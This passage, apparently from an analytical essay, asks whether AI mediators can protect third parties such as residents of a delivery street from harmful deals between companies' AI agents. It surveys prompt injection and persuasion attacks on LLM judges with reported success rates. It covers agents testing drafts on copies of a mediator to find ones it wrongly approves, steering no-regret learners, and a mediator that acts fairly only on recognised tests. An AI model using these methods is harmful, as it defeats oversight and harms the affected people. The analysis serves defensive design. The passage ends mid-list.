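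Control of a bottleneck made a similar difference in a simulated hospital, one of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues set. When the researchers told agents to collude, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies got what they wanted more reliably. Groups made up only of departments did worse because they could do less by themselves.

A platform can block only the violations it checks for. In the three markets that Wang and colleagues ran, the platform compared each listing's title with the seller's inventory and blocked mismatches. Agents still posted 292 of the 318 items they tried to list without owning them.

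Better inspection can remove most of the reason to cheat. In a later test by Wang and colleagues, agents told to exploit other traders earned an average of $33 a week, compared with $20 under ordinary instructions. When the researchers excluded the sales that an inspection would have stopped, the averages fell to $18.18 and $17.65. This recalculation assumes that inspection always reveals the problem and that the buyer then refuses the item, so it shows the most such checks could achieve.

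Some harms never pass through a point that anyone controls. For example, if two companies' agents secretly agreed to raise prices, no barrier could screen out the agreed prices, because they would look like ordinary ones.

Ivanov and colleagues note that agents would have another reason to join a mediator if it had information they lacked. For example, the city could give its mediator live data on roadworks and traffic to use in planning routes for companies that accept its terms. The data would have to be worth more than 2 to each of A and B to keep them from choosing X.

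The city would have to enforce this itself by refusing to sell or publish the data. Everyone else who could have used the data, from bus companies to cyclists, would then go without it. The information must also go out of date quickly, because if A and B could learn the best route in the first week and use it for a year, they would need the mediator only once.

### Why agents might choose the mediator anyway

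Some writers expect intermediaries to survive because they do useful work. *The Agentic Economy* points out that a platform can help people find trading partners, check that those partners are genuine, settle disputes and make sure deals comply with regulations. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that even if AI agents could negotiate licences cheaply, artists might still prefer a publisher or record label that provides money up front, takes on risk or reaches a larger audience.

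In the bargain between A and B, such services can take the place of part of the fine. If they are worth v to each company after the mediator's fee, the companies will stay when

v + q × F > 2

With a fine of 4 and a 25% chance of detection, services worth just over 1 to each company would be enough.

Help finding a partner can be valuable in a large market. McAleer and colleagues simulated a game in which each player picks a partner and earns a reward only if the partner picks them too. Their mediator paired up delegating players who had failed to find a match, and its advantage grew with the number of players. But agents no longer need this service once they have met. Insurance and dispute resolution last as long as the contract, so they probably give agents more reason to stay with the mediator.

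Mediated deals may also be safer for the agents' owners, depending on the law. Suppose the residents can sue for their losses, and the two companies share the damages equally. If the residents win with probability p, each company expects 5 − 4p from X and 3 − p from Y, so liability alone leads both to prefer Y when p is above two-thirds.

The city could make Y more attractive by protecting companies from lawsuits over mediated deals. Each company would then be certain to get 3 from Y, and would prefer Y to X whenever p, the residents' chance of winning, was above one half. This protection would help the residents if p was between one half and two-thirds, because the companies would switch from X to Y. If p was above two-thirds, the companies would choose Y anyway, so the protection would only take away the residents' compensation.

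Voluntary use has some experimental support. In the marketplace that Ng and Shen ran, traders used a mediator for 58% of their trades. But that mediator didn't require them to give up anything for outsiders, whereas A and B each lose 2 if Y is chosen over X.

A company's preference for the mediator also has no effect unless its agent acts on it. In the simulated markets, Wang and colleagues gave some agents sales targets and deadlines without telling them to break any rules. Across five models, attempts to promise the same item to more than one buyer rose from 71 to 107. An agent with a deadline might likewise skip the mediator, even if its owner would rather wait for the safer deal.

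## Whether the mediator can be deceived

Agents that stay with the mediator can still try to mislead it. Unlike the mediators in the two trials with language models, a mediator that protects the residents of the delivery street has to read a contract, ask questions about it and weigh the answers, and the companies' agents write most of what it reads.

### Four kinds of deception

Suppose the companies plan to send 28 lorries a night down the street, and the mediator must decide whether that is too many. The companies' agents could mislead it in four ways:

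- False claims: they say that only seven lorries will use the street.
- Selected evidence: they measure the noise on 20 nights and submit the five quietest. Every figure they give is true.
- Persuasive framing: they hide nothing, but argue that a street with shops on the ground floor is not really residential, so the usual limit should not apply.
- Prompt injection: they put text in an annex that the mediator's language model takes for an instruction from the city, and the model approves the contract.

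Human mediators regularly deal with false claims, selected evidence and framing, but prompt injection has no close counterpart in their work. A human mediator who finds the words "approve this contract" in an annex knows that one of the parties wrote them and that the parties cannot give her orders. A language model receives the city's instructions and the companies' documents as one stream of text, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions. It has to work out which parts to obey and sometimes gets this wrong.

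The nearest human equivalent to an injected instruction is a forged letter from the mediator's employer, but a human mediator can phone her employer to check who wrote it. An injected instruction might make a model approve a contract that it would otherwise classify as harmful, so testing how well the model understands contracts would not reveal this weakness.

### The MIT competition

Prompt injection can work in a negotiation between AI agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and each negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. An early version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Clubic reports a later total of more than 180,000.

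In the early version, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. But it came in the bottom 4% for its opponents' satisfaction, which the organisers counted in the overall ranking, so it did not win.

The agent with the best combined results analysed each negotiation at length beforehand, and its instructions included safeguards to keep opponents from learning its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed, the 99th for the total value it created and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

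This outcome offers limited reassurance, because only the organisers' scoring penalised the injecting agent's behaviour. A company that signs one contract and cares only about the price would lose nothing by treating the other side's software badly.

The competition had no mediator, and newer models may resist such instructions better than GPT-4o-mini did. But many of the newer models in Liu's test of representatives also obeyed instructions that the other side had hidden in its messages. A mediator with the same weakness could do more damage than a representative, because it may know both sides' secrets and have the power to approve the deal.

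### How often models acting as judges are misled

The closest evidence about mediators comes from language models that act as judges, which read text from an interested party and return a score or verdict. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injection attacks on such judges succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were more robust, but attacks on them still succeeded 25% to 46% of the time. With all the tested defences combined, the strongest attack worked 42% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are more than two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

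A judge's security can also depend on details its operator might overlook. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes tests on 12 models in which the choice of template for the judge's instructions changed its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. Standard attacks failed against a commercial judging service from Alibaba, but a combination of two techniques raised the average scores it gave from about 1.5 to over 6.

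At least one newer design resists injected instructions well but is easy to persuade. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) studied Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that can return only a probability, a score or a choice from a list. They cite a test in which injected instructions produced the attacker's chosen answer 1.8% of the time. In their own experiment, they added comments that argued for a wrong answer but contained no new facts, each labelled as coming from an outsider. These comments overturned 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions, and between 47% and 67% of those made by five other models of the same type.

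The comments overturned 22% of Jev's correct answers to yes-or-no questions, but 66% of its correct answers when it had to reach an overall judgement about a long story. Deciding whether a 40-page contract would disturb a street is probably more like judging the story.

The attacker had some advantages that the companies' agents might lack. It knew the right answer, saw Jev's exact probabilities and could query Jev up to 100 times per question, although successful attacks needed only 14 on average. Agents that can test arguments in advance, which the next section discusses, would be in a similar position. But the attacker was limited by the fairly small model that wrote its comments. When a stronger model wrote them for 59 of the questions, the success rate rose from 34% to 58%, counting only successes in which an independent check found no added facts.

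Persuasion has less effect when the judge can check the answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked 14 models to grade incorrect maths solutions with and without persuasive sentences, such as a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. In the worst case, the average grade rose by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warning the judges only partly helped. Appeals to pity led one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to give lower grades on all six sets of problems. A shift of a few percent would matter only for a contract close to the limit.

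Some LLM judges can be fooled without an argument. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges accepted meaningless answers, some only a punctuation mark, as correct up to 80% of the time. Models they retrained to resist this were much more robust, so developers can fix a specific weakness once they know about it.

Filtering out manipulative language would probably not be enough to protect a mediator. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 techniques for misleading models that judge answers about images, and found almost no relation between how much persuasive rhetoric an explanation contained and how far it misled the judges. A mediator might also favour whichever side it hears first. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors, early impressions tended to persist.

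A mediator that nobody can persuade would not solve the city's problem, because it would also ignore the residents when they were right. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, make this point about judges, who should respond to good arguments but not to the advocate's skill alone. They give a language model acting as judge the same case several times, with arguments from stronger and weaker advocates, and record how its decisions vary. They use 15 appeals on which the human judges disagreed, so that neither answer is obviously wrong. The city could run a similar test before appointing a mediator. The more the mediator's decisions depended on who had written the argument, the more the companies would gain by paying for a better agent.

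### AI mediators in disputes between people

Trials with people show that AI mediators can be useful, but they don't show that the mediators can cope with lies. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people played a seller arguing with an AI buyer about a refund and bad reviews. Some had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none. The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke, while the human mediators had no clear effect. The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

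Disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

The ability to suggest trade-offs could carry over to bargaining between AI agents, because two companies also value things differently. Attention to tone may also be useful, since friendly agents reached more deals in the MIT competition. But the mediator in the refund dispute could see both sides' stated preferences, and the experiment paid sellers according to the preferences they stated. A company's agent would instead state whatever preferences would get it the best terms.

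*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested mediators on simulated people in six scenarios from Harvard's negotiation training materials. In the hardest setting, agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with a mediator designed to deal with social problems and by 7.0 points with a basic one. A language model measured agreement from what the participants said.

This is a reasonable way to measure whether a mediator brings people together, but it would count fake agreement as progress. It would also give a high score to a mediator that one side had tricked into recommending a harmful contract, as long as everyone accepted the contract.

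### What silence can reveal

Economic theory is more encouraging about false claims and hidden evidence if the companies can prove what they say. Suppose the city charges the companies £500 a month for each lorry they send down the street every night. The mediator knows that contracts of this kind involve 7, 14, 21 or 28 lorries, each equally often. A signed delivery schedule shows the true number, and the companies can withhold it but cannot forge it.

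If all companies kept their schedules secret, the mediator would charge for the average of 17.5 lorries, or £8,750. Companies with 7 or 14 lorries would pay less by showing their schedules, so they would show them. The companies still silent would then be those with 21 or 28 lorries, and the mediator would raise their charge to £12,250. Companies with 21 lorries would then pay less, £10,500, by showing their schedules. Only companies with 28 lorries would gain nothing by showing theirs, so the mediator could charge silent companies the full £14,000.

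Economists call this process unravelling. Paul Milgrom published a version of the argument in 1981, and he and John Roberts developed it further in 1986. The argument does not apply to cheap talk, which means claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can verify. Wang, Chi and Jiang explain that a rational listener ignores cheap talk from someone whose interests differ enough from its own. If the companies could only state a number, they would all say seven, and the mediator would learn nothing.

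The mediator must also know that the schedule exists. Suppose that one contract in five has no written schedule, regardless of how many lorries the company has. Companies with 28 lorries can then hide their schedule and pretend they never had one. The average harm among silent companies falls to £11,375, so charging that amount saves those with 28 lorries £2,625 a month. Honest companies with seven lorries and no schedule also pay £11,375, instead of £3,500. The city could prevent both problems by requiring all companies to keep a schedule.

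Selected evidence works in a similar way, because the mediator does not know what is missing. Suppose the noise exceeds the limit on half of all nights. If the mediator picked five nights at random, there would be only a 3% chance that all five were within the limit. But if the companies measured 20 nights, there would be a 99% chance that at least five were within the limit, and the companies could submit only those. If the mediator knew about all 20 measurements, it could ask for the other 15 and assume the worst if the companies refused. The mediator would be safer still if it chose the nights itself.

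A mediator that does not know what to ask for can still learn the facts from an opposing party. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between informed parties with sufficiently opposed interests can bring out the facts even when the decision-maker is naive. The two companies cannot check each other in this way because they both want the contract, but the residents' representative could check them by measuring the noise independently.

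The representative has to hear the companies' claims to respond to them. Private conversations, like those in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, would remove this protection unless the mediator passed each important claim to the representative for a reply.

### Forms, fines and a second decision

Demanding proof does not protect a mediator against framing, which can mislead without withholding any fact, or against an instruction hidden in a genuine document. The table compares this defence with three others.

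| Defence | False claims | Selected evidence | Framing | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand proof and treat silence as bad news | Strong | Strong if the mediator knows what is missing | None | None |
| Accept forms instead of free text | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Fine companies for proven lies | Strong if someone can check | Only with a duty to submit everything | None | Some |
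| Decide without the companies' unverified text | Strong | Weak | Strong outside the contract | Strong outside the contract |

With a form, the companies' agents would enter the number of lorries, the times and the route in separate fields. A field that accepts only a number cannot hold an argument or an instruction. Jev's results show that restricting the mediator's answers is not enough. It could reply only in a fixed format, yet free text from outsiders still changed a third of its correct decisions.

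A party can enter a false number in a form as easily as a true one, just as a seller can give Cognizant's arbiter a false price limit. A form also covers only the harms its designers thought of, so it would miss an unusual clause.

The mediator's question should be as precise as the form. Wang, Chi and Jiang recommend explicit thresholds and definitions, because whatever a question leaves open can be exploited through framing. For example, "How many lorries will pass homes between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.?" leaves less to argue about than "Will this contract disturb the residents?"

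Precise answers also make lies easier to punish. Residents can count lorries to disprove "at most seven a night", but they would struggle to disprove "minimal disturbance". Claiming seven lorries instead of 28 would save the companies £10,500 a month. As with direct deals, the fine needed to deter the lie depends on the chance of detection. If the city also collects the missing £10,500 whenever it catches the lie, the fine must exceed £10,500 at a 50% chance of detection, but £1,200 is enough at 90%.

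Such a fine would not cover selected evidence, because every submitted figure is true. The city could require the companies to sign a statement that they have submitted all their measurements, so that leaving any out would be a provable lie. It could also fine them for injected instructions, because an honest company has no reason to put orders to the mediator in a contract. But somebody would have to find the instructions first, and the companies might say that they came from a supplier's document. Framing is harder to punish, because companies must be free to argue their case.

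Another safeguard is to separate the part of the mediator that reads documents from the part that acts. A language model could read the documents and fill in the form, while a simple program that receives only the form makes the decision. The language model would be unable to move money or send messages, even if an injected instruction told it to. The instruction could still make it enter seven lorries instead of 28, which may be all the companies want.

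Wang, Chi and Jiang designed a defence for the decision itself. Their system makes the decision once with all the text and once without the text from unauthorised sources. If the answers differ, it uses the one it reached without that text and reports an attempted manipulation. This blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev. Prompt-based defences, such as telling the model that the comments were unverified opinions, blocked 41% to 57%. When the attacker adapted to the prompt-based defences, they reduced the attacker's success rate by only 24% to 38%. An attacker cannot adapt to the two-decision system in this way, because nothing in the unauthorised text affects the final answer.

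That guarantee covers outside influence but not ordinary mistakes. Jev got 80 of the 300 test questions wrong before anyone tried to mislead it, and the system would keep those errors. The system also holds back changes based on outsiders' comments, even when the comments are right. If a resident warned that the route passed a hospice, for example, an official would have to confirm the warning before it could affect the decision.

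Deciding which text to leave out is difficult in mediation. The system assumes that the original case record is trustworthy, so it offers no protection against hostile text inside it. For the night lorries, the main record is the contract, which the companies' agents wrote. The city could require a standard contract in which the companies fill in only numbers, dates and routes, and have a person read any additional clause. That would suit deliveries, where a few figures describe most of the harm, but contracts with many unusual terms would require more human readers.

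## Whether agents can predict the mediator

In game theory, a mediator works because the players know its plan, as they did in the trial by Tewolde and colleagues. But agents that know how a mediator decides can also, without lying, draft a harmful contract that it will approve, so only some plans are safe to disclose.

### When publishing the plan is safe

Suppose the companies could earn £10,000 a month by secretly running lorries down the delivery street at night. The mediator picks three months out of ten at random, and inspectors check the street in those months. If the companies are caught, they lose that month's earnings and pay a £25,000 fine. Breaking the rule every month would earn them an average of 0.7 × £10,000 − 0.3 × £25,000 = −£500 a month, so they do better to obey.

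The city can safely publish the fine and the 30% rate. It only has to hide which months the mediator has picked, because the companies would otherwise drive in the other seven. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a correlated equilibrium likewise combines public probabilities with private recommendations. Publishing the probabilities does no harm because, in equilibrium, players who know them still do best by following their recommendations.

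But if the mediator's plan is flawed, companies that can read it will see at once how to exploit it. Suppose the mediator approves any contract that keeps the average noise between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. below a limit. The companies could send all 28 lorries between 3:00 and 3:15, which would wake the whole street but barely raise the average.

Hiding the mediator's rule would slow down agents trying to exploit it, but honest companies would not know how to comply, and the residents could not check whether the mediator had followed the rule. Secrecy would also become less effective over time, since every verdict reveals something about how the mediator decides.

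### Choosing the draft that passes

Agents may be able to predict a mediator that runs on a language model, even though it has no short rule to publish. If they know the mediator's model and instructions, they can run a copy and test contracts on it in private.

Suppose the mediator wrongly approves 2% of harmful contracts. An agent that can foresee its verdicts writes 100 harmful drafts and submits one that will pass. If the mediator's errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is

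1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A more accurate mediator would help only if drafts were hard to produce. If the mediator's error rate were 0.1%, the agent would need about 2,000 drafts to have the same chance, which is not many for a language model.

Prediction does not have to be perfect. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent predicts equally well for drafts that would pass and drafts that would fail, and that it submits one draft it expects to pass.

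| Accuracy of the agent's predictions | Chance that a harmful contract passes |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 64% |
| 100% | 87% |

If an agent predicts the mediator's decisions with 90% accuracy, most of the drafts it expects to pass would fail, because so few of all the drafts would pass. If it could submit ten of those drafts in turn, it would still have about an 81% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that can't predict the mediator would have an 87% chance if it could submit all 100 drafts.

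The usual test of a mediator, on randomly chosen harmful contracts, would miss this problem. It would correctly measure an error rate of 2%, but agents that can predict the mediator would pick the harmful contracts it wrongly approves. Suppose one company in five wants a harmful contract, and the mediator approves every harmless one. About one approved contract in 200 would be harmful if agents could not predict the mediator, compared with more than one in six if they could predict it perfectly and each had 100 drafts to choose from.

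Independence is a strong assumption, since drafts of the same contract are similar. If the 100 drafts fell into ten groups and the mediator treated all the drafts in a group alike, the chance of finding one that passes would drop to 18%. If it treated all 100 alike, the chance would be 2%. But an error that covers a whole group is more useful to the agent that finds it. A wording that hides night deliveries from the mediator once would probably do so again in the next contract, and the agent could share it with other agents.

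### Mediators that learn from past deals

A mediator could try to correct its mistakes by learning from the results of earlier contracts. This makes it predictable in another way, because the companies choose some of the contracts it learns from.

In economics, a Stackelberg leader is a player that commits to a strategy before the other player responds. The game's Stackelberg value is the most the leader can earn on average when the other player responds in its own best interest. This value is never lower than what the leader would get in a Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher. A mediator with a fixed public plan is a leader, but one that adjusts to past deals can end up as the follower.

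Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied play against a no-regret learner, which over many rounds does about as well on average as it would have done by sticking to the best single move. They proved that a strategic player can always get at least roughly the Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by committing to its best strategy before the learner responds, provided that none of the learner's moves is dominated. The player uses that strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is clearly the learner's best, and the learner soon settles on that response.

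Suppose the mediator can't tell whether a new contract is harmful but sees the results afterwards. A harmless contract earns the companies £3,000 and the residents £2,000, perhaps because the companies pay towards repairing the road. A harmful one earns the companies £10,000 and costs the residents £14,000. The mediator approves new contracts as long as the residents have not lost money overall.

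The companies can then submit seven harmless contracts followed by a harmful one, and repeat. The residents gain 7 × £2,000 = £14,000 and lose it all on the eighth contract. The companies average £3,875 a contract, compared with £3,000 if they were always honest. The mediator's regret is zero, because the residents would also have gained nothing if it had refused every contract.

A fixed rule would protect the residents better. If the mediator announced that it would refuse the companies' next three contracts after any harmful one, a harmful contract would earn them an extra £7,000 but then cost them £9,000. They would cheat only when they expected to submit fewer than three more contracts.

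The Stackelberg value in this example is £3,875. Deng and colleagues show that the companies can't do noticeably better than this over time against a no-regret learner with only two moves, such as approving and refusing, but sometimes can against a learner with three. The table is based on an example from Deng and colleagues, with 0.01 in place of a vanishingly small number, and lists the strategic player's payoff first.

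| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player: top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Player: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because a player known to choose "bottom" more than half the time would make the learner choose "middle". But many common learning methods nearly always choose the move that would have earned the most over all past rounds. Against such a learner, the player can choose "top" for 500 rounds and "bottom" for the next 500. The learner chooses "left" until a few rounds after the switch. By then "middle" has a past total of almost −500 and "right" has a total of 0, so the learner chooses "right" until nearly the end. The player earns 2 in each round the learner chooses "right", for an average of about 1 over the whole game.

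In the second half, the learner would have earned 1 a round by choosing "middle", but its long memory of the first half hid this. A mediator that gives old and new deals equal weight could make the same mistake with a company that builds a good record and then changes its behaviour.

Developers can prevent this kind of exploitation with a stricter learning rule, known as no swap regret. For each move, the learner compares its results in the rounds when it made that move with what another move would have earned in those same rounds. Here the comparison would show that "middle" beat "right" in the rounds when the learner chose "right". Deng and colleagues prove that such a learner never gives the other player much more than the Stackelberg value. However, the rule would not stop the companies' pattern of seven harmless contracts and one harmful one, which earns them exactly that value.

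Random errors in the mediator's records would not reliably protect it either. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) compares the learner to a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that would have been most rewarding to cover in past kicks. A kicker who knows this can choose each kick partly for its effect on the next dive. Under certain conditions, she gains even if the goalkeeper's records contain errors that she never sees.

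Her total gain grows only with the square root of the number of kicks, so with a hundred times as many kicks, her gain per kick is a tenth as large. That limit depends on the game being zero-sum. Contracts are not zero-sum, since a harmless one benefits both sides, and in games that aren't zero-sum the gain per round need not shrink at all.

Finding the best way to steer a learner can be very hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their result is about the hardest games, which they constructed from a difficult problem about networks. But the companies need only a profitable plan, and can work out the pattern of seven and one with simple arithmetic.

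### When being predictable builds trust

Prediction can also help the party being predicted. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move in advance.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes all $150,000. Alice therefore keeps her money in the bank, and neither side gains anything.

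Bobble then shares the assistant's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and see what it will do. If she always paid for the test, Bobble would never cheat, but then she would be tempted to skip it. In the equilibrium where they do business, she tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the test cost only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750.

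Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulation takes few enough resources, there is an equilibrium in which both sides do better than they could without simulation. Some games with ties are exceptions.

A mediator is in Bobble's position when a company decides whether to tell it how much the night route saves, or when the residents decide whether to rely on its approval. If the company and the residents can first run the mediator on sample contracts, they can see whether it leaks secrets or favours one side.

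Simulation is harmful when the simulated player needs to keep something private. In a zero-sum game, it can never help the player being simulated. Kovařík and colleagues also describe two people who could start a profitable business together. One of them would protect her share with a password, but if her partner could simulate her choice, he would steal the money. She therefore refuses to join him, and neither of them profits. The mediator's inspection months are like the password, because the companies can profit from knowing them.

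Simulation also builds trust only if the simulated program later does the real job and behaves the same way there. The digital fingerprints described earlier could show that nobody had replaced the mediator's model after the test, but not that the model would treat a real contract like a test contract. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluators must allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it. A captured mediator that recognised the residents' sample contracts as tests could judge them fairly and then favour the companies on real contracts.

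### Random decisions

The mediator could make itself harder to predict by deciding partly at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns the probabilities of the other player's moves but not which move will come up. Against such a simulator, randomness protects a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move with probability one third, as well as a password chosen at random.

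But simulation can destroy trust. In their version of the trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it cheats. Once she has paid for a simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, because she then at least breaks even on average. Bob therefore has no reason to offer a robot that cooperates more often than that. Alice can foresee that she wouldn't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't pay for it, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

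Kovařík and colleagues find that cooperation can return if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with $10,000 to gain and $25,000 to lose. Bob prefers full trust, but his robot must now cooperate about 88% of the time to get it. This leaves Alice a profit if simulation is cheap. The residents could similarly let a new mediator handle short contracts before relying on it for long ones.

A mediator that randomises its verdicts has the same problem as Bob's robot. If it approved a harmful contract, it could blame chance, and the residents would need a long record to show that it was cheating. The mediator should therefore randomise which contracts it examines more closely and keep the definition of harm fixed. It could also publish its random numbers in encrypted form before the companies submit anything and reveal the key later, so that anyone could check the draw.

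Suppose the city has five different models, each with an independent 2% error rate, and picks one at random after the companies have submitted their contract. An agent that can predict all five will choose the draft that fools the most models. The best of 100 drafts usually fools one or two of the five, so the agent's chance of success falls from 87% with a single model to about 27%.

Requiring two fixed models to approve every contract would reduce the chance further, to about 4%. However, if each model wrongly refused 5% of harmless contracts, the pair would refuse almost 10%. Both calculations are optimistic, because models with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes.

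### Limits, delays and plans that stay safe

The city could limit how many times the companies may submit a contract for the same street. An agent that can't predict the verdict has a 6% chance of getting a harmful contract through in three attempts and an 87% chance in 100 attempts. The limit should apply to the street, not the company, because otherwise the companies could submit more drafts through subsidiaries.

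A fee for each attempt would leave honest companies free to revise their contracts. An agent that can't predict the mediator has a 2% chance per attempt of winning a contract worth £10,000, so any fee above £200 makes guessing unprofitable. The city could charge the same fee for testing a draft on an official copy of the mediator. Residents checking how it behaves could still afford a few runs, while a company would need about 50 on average to find a harmful draft that passes. But if companies can run their own copy, they pay no fee until they have a draft they know will pass.

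Delayed review makes private copies less useful. The mediator would approve a one-year contract provisionally and review it after a month, using noise measurements from the street. If the review catches 80% of harmful contracts, the companies expect each one to earn them £10,000 in the first month and 0.2 × £110,000 = £22,000 after that. They would still propose harmful contracts unless the city fined them more than £40,000 for each cancelled contract. The residents would lose £14,000 in the first month, and honest companies would have to wait for the review before they could count on their contracts.

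The agents would struggle to get a harmful contract through the review by rewording it, because the review depends on what the lorries do. They may well be able to predict the outcome, but that would give them a reason not to submit such a contract.

The best defence against prediction is a plan that stays safe when everyone knows it, such as the £14,000 monthly charge for night deliveries. Even an agent with a perfect copy of the mediator couldn't find wording that avoids the charge. This works when the city can measure the harm and put a price on it.

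Where the mediator has to use judgement, the city can test how safe its plan is by paying people and AI agents to attack it. They should have full access to the mediator and earn a prize for each harmful contract it approves. The city should measure how long they take to find the first one, since the average error rate does not show what a determined search can find. Finding none would be encouraging, but it would show only that agents with similar abilities and budgets are likely to fail too.

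## Whether a mediator weaker than the agents can protect people

The mediator on the delivery street will probably run on a cheaper or older model than the companies' agents. A pessimist would expect the residents to lose, because a weaker party cannot see what it is giving away. Suppose the agents offer to ban night deliveries in return for a clause that lets either company pass its work to a subsidiary. The mediator may count this as a win without noticing that the ban doesn't bind the subsidiary.

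An optimist would reply that the mediator only has to check the deal the agents propose, not out-negotiate them. Checking a deal may be much easier than devising one, and the mediator can still veto the deal even if it is weaker than the agents.

### Checking an answer instead of finding one

Suppose the haulage firm has 12 lorries and 60 shops to supply. Finding a timetable that reaches every shop on time and keeps lorries off the delivery street at night could take a powerful computer a long time. But once the firm's agent has found one, a simple program can quickly check it by going through the list of stops. Computer scientists call the party that finds the answer the prover and the one that checks it the verifier.

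If the firm's agent says that no such timetable exists, that claim is much harder to check, because the verifier would have to rule out every possible timetable. The city should therefore make the companies show that a deal is harmless, in a form the mediator can check, instead of making the mediator show that it is harmful.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good verifier. Its approvals must track the truth, checking an answer must take far less work than producing one, and it must hold up against an opponent trained to fool it. The paper argues that such verifiers exist only where formal rules settle the question, as in mathematical proofs, computer programs and games. That would include checking a timetable but not judging whether a contract "will not disturb the residents".

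Even for plain facts, it is unclear how often checking an answer is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that language models were better at checking invented facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites one study that found no advantage for checking on factual questions and another in which models were better at producing than checking.

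Checking also gets harder as the other side improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers rejected fewer wrong answers when a more capable model had written them. On answers from strong models, GPT-4o and the small verifier Qwen2.5-7B helped about equally little.

A weak verifier may not notice when it has failed to understand something. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model questioned another about its answers to very hard exam questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, the answers it accepted unchanged were 27.9 percentage points more accurate than the rest. When the much smaller Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet 4.6, the answers it accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. The paper attributes this to Haiku challenging answers it vaguely recognised and accepting those it could not evaluate at all.

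*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which covers similar pairings on 513 questions, cautions that Haiku's negative result could be due to chance. Still, Haiku's acceptance of an answer was not evidence that the answer was right. The city should therefore let a weak mediator approve a contract only if it passes every item on a list of checks, not merely because the mediator found nothing wrong.

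### Debate before a weaker judge

A weak mediator might do better if a strong model argued against the contract. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two strong AI systems take opposite sides before a weaker judge and narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it.

Suppose the companies' agent says the contract keeps the street quiet at night. The opposing agent replies that clause 31 allows night deliveries to the depot. The companies' agent answers that the depot is a mile away. The opposing agent then points to a definition on page 2 that counts the street as part of the depot. The judge now has to read one definition instead of 40 pages. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of the transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that a very small part can be enough even for complex questions.

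A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but the dishonest one claims that it is, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims about the ranges must be false, but neither debater can work out which. A company's agent might similarly spread a harmful plan over hundreds of clauses that each look harmless.

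Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into parts.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each part is true.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
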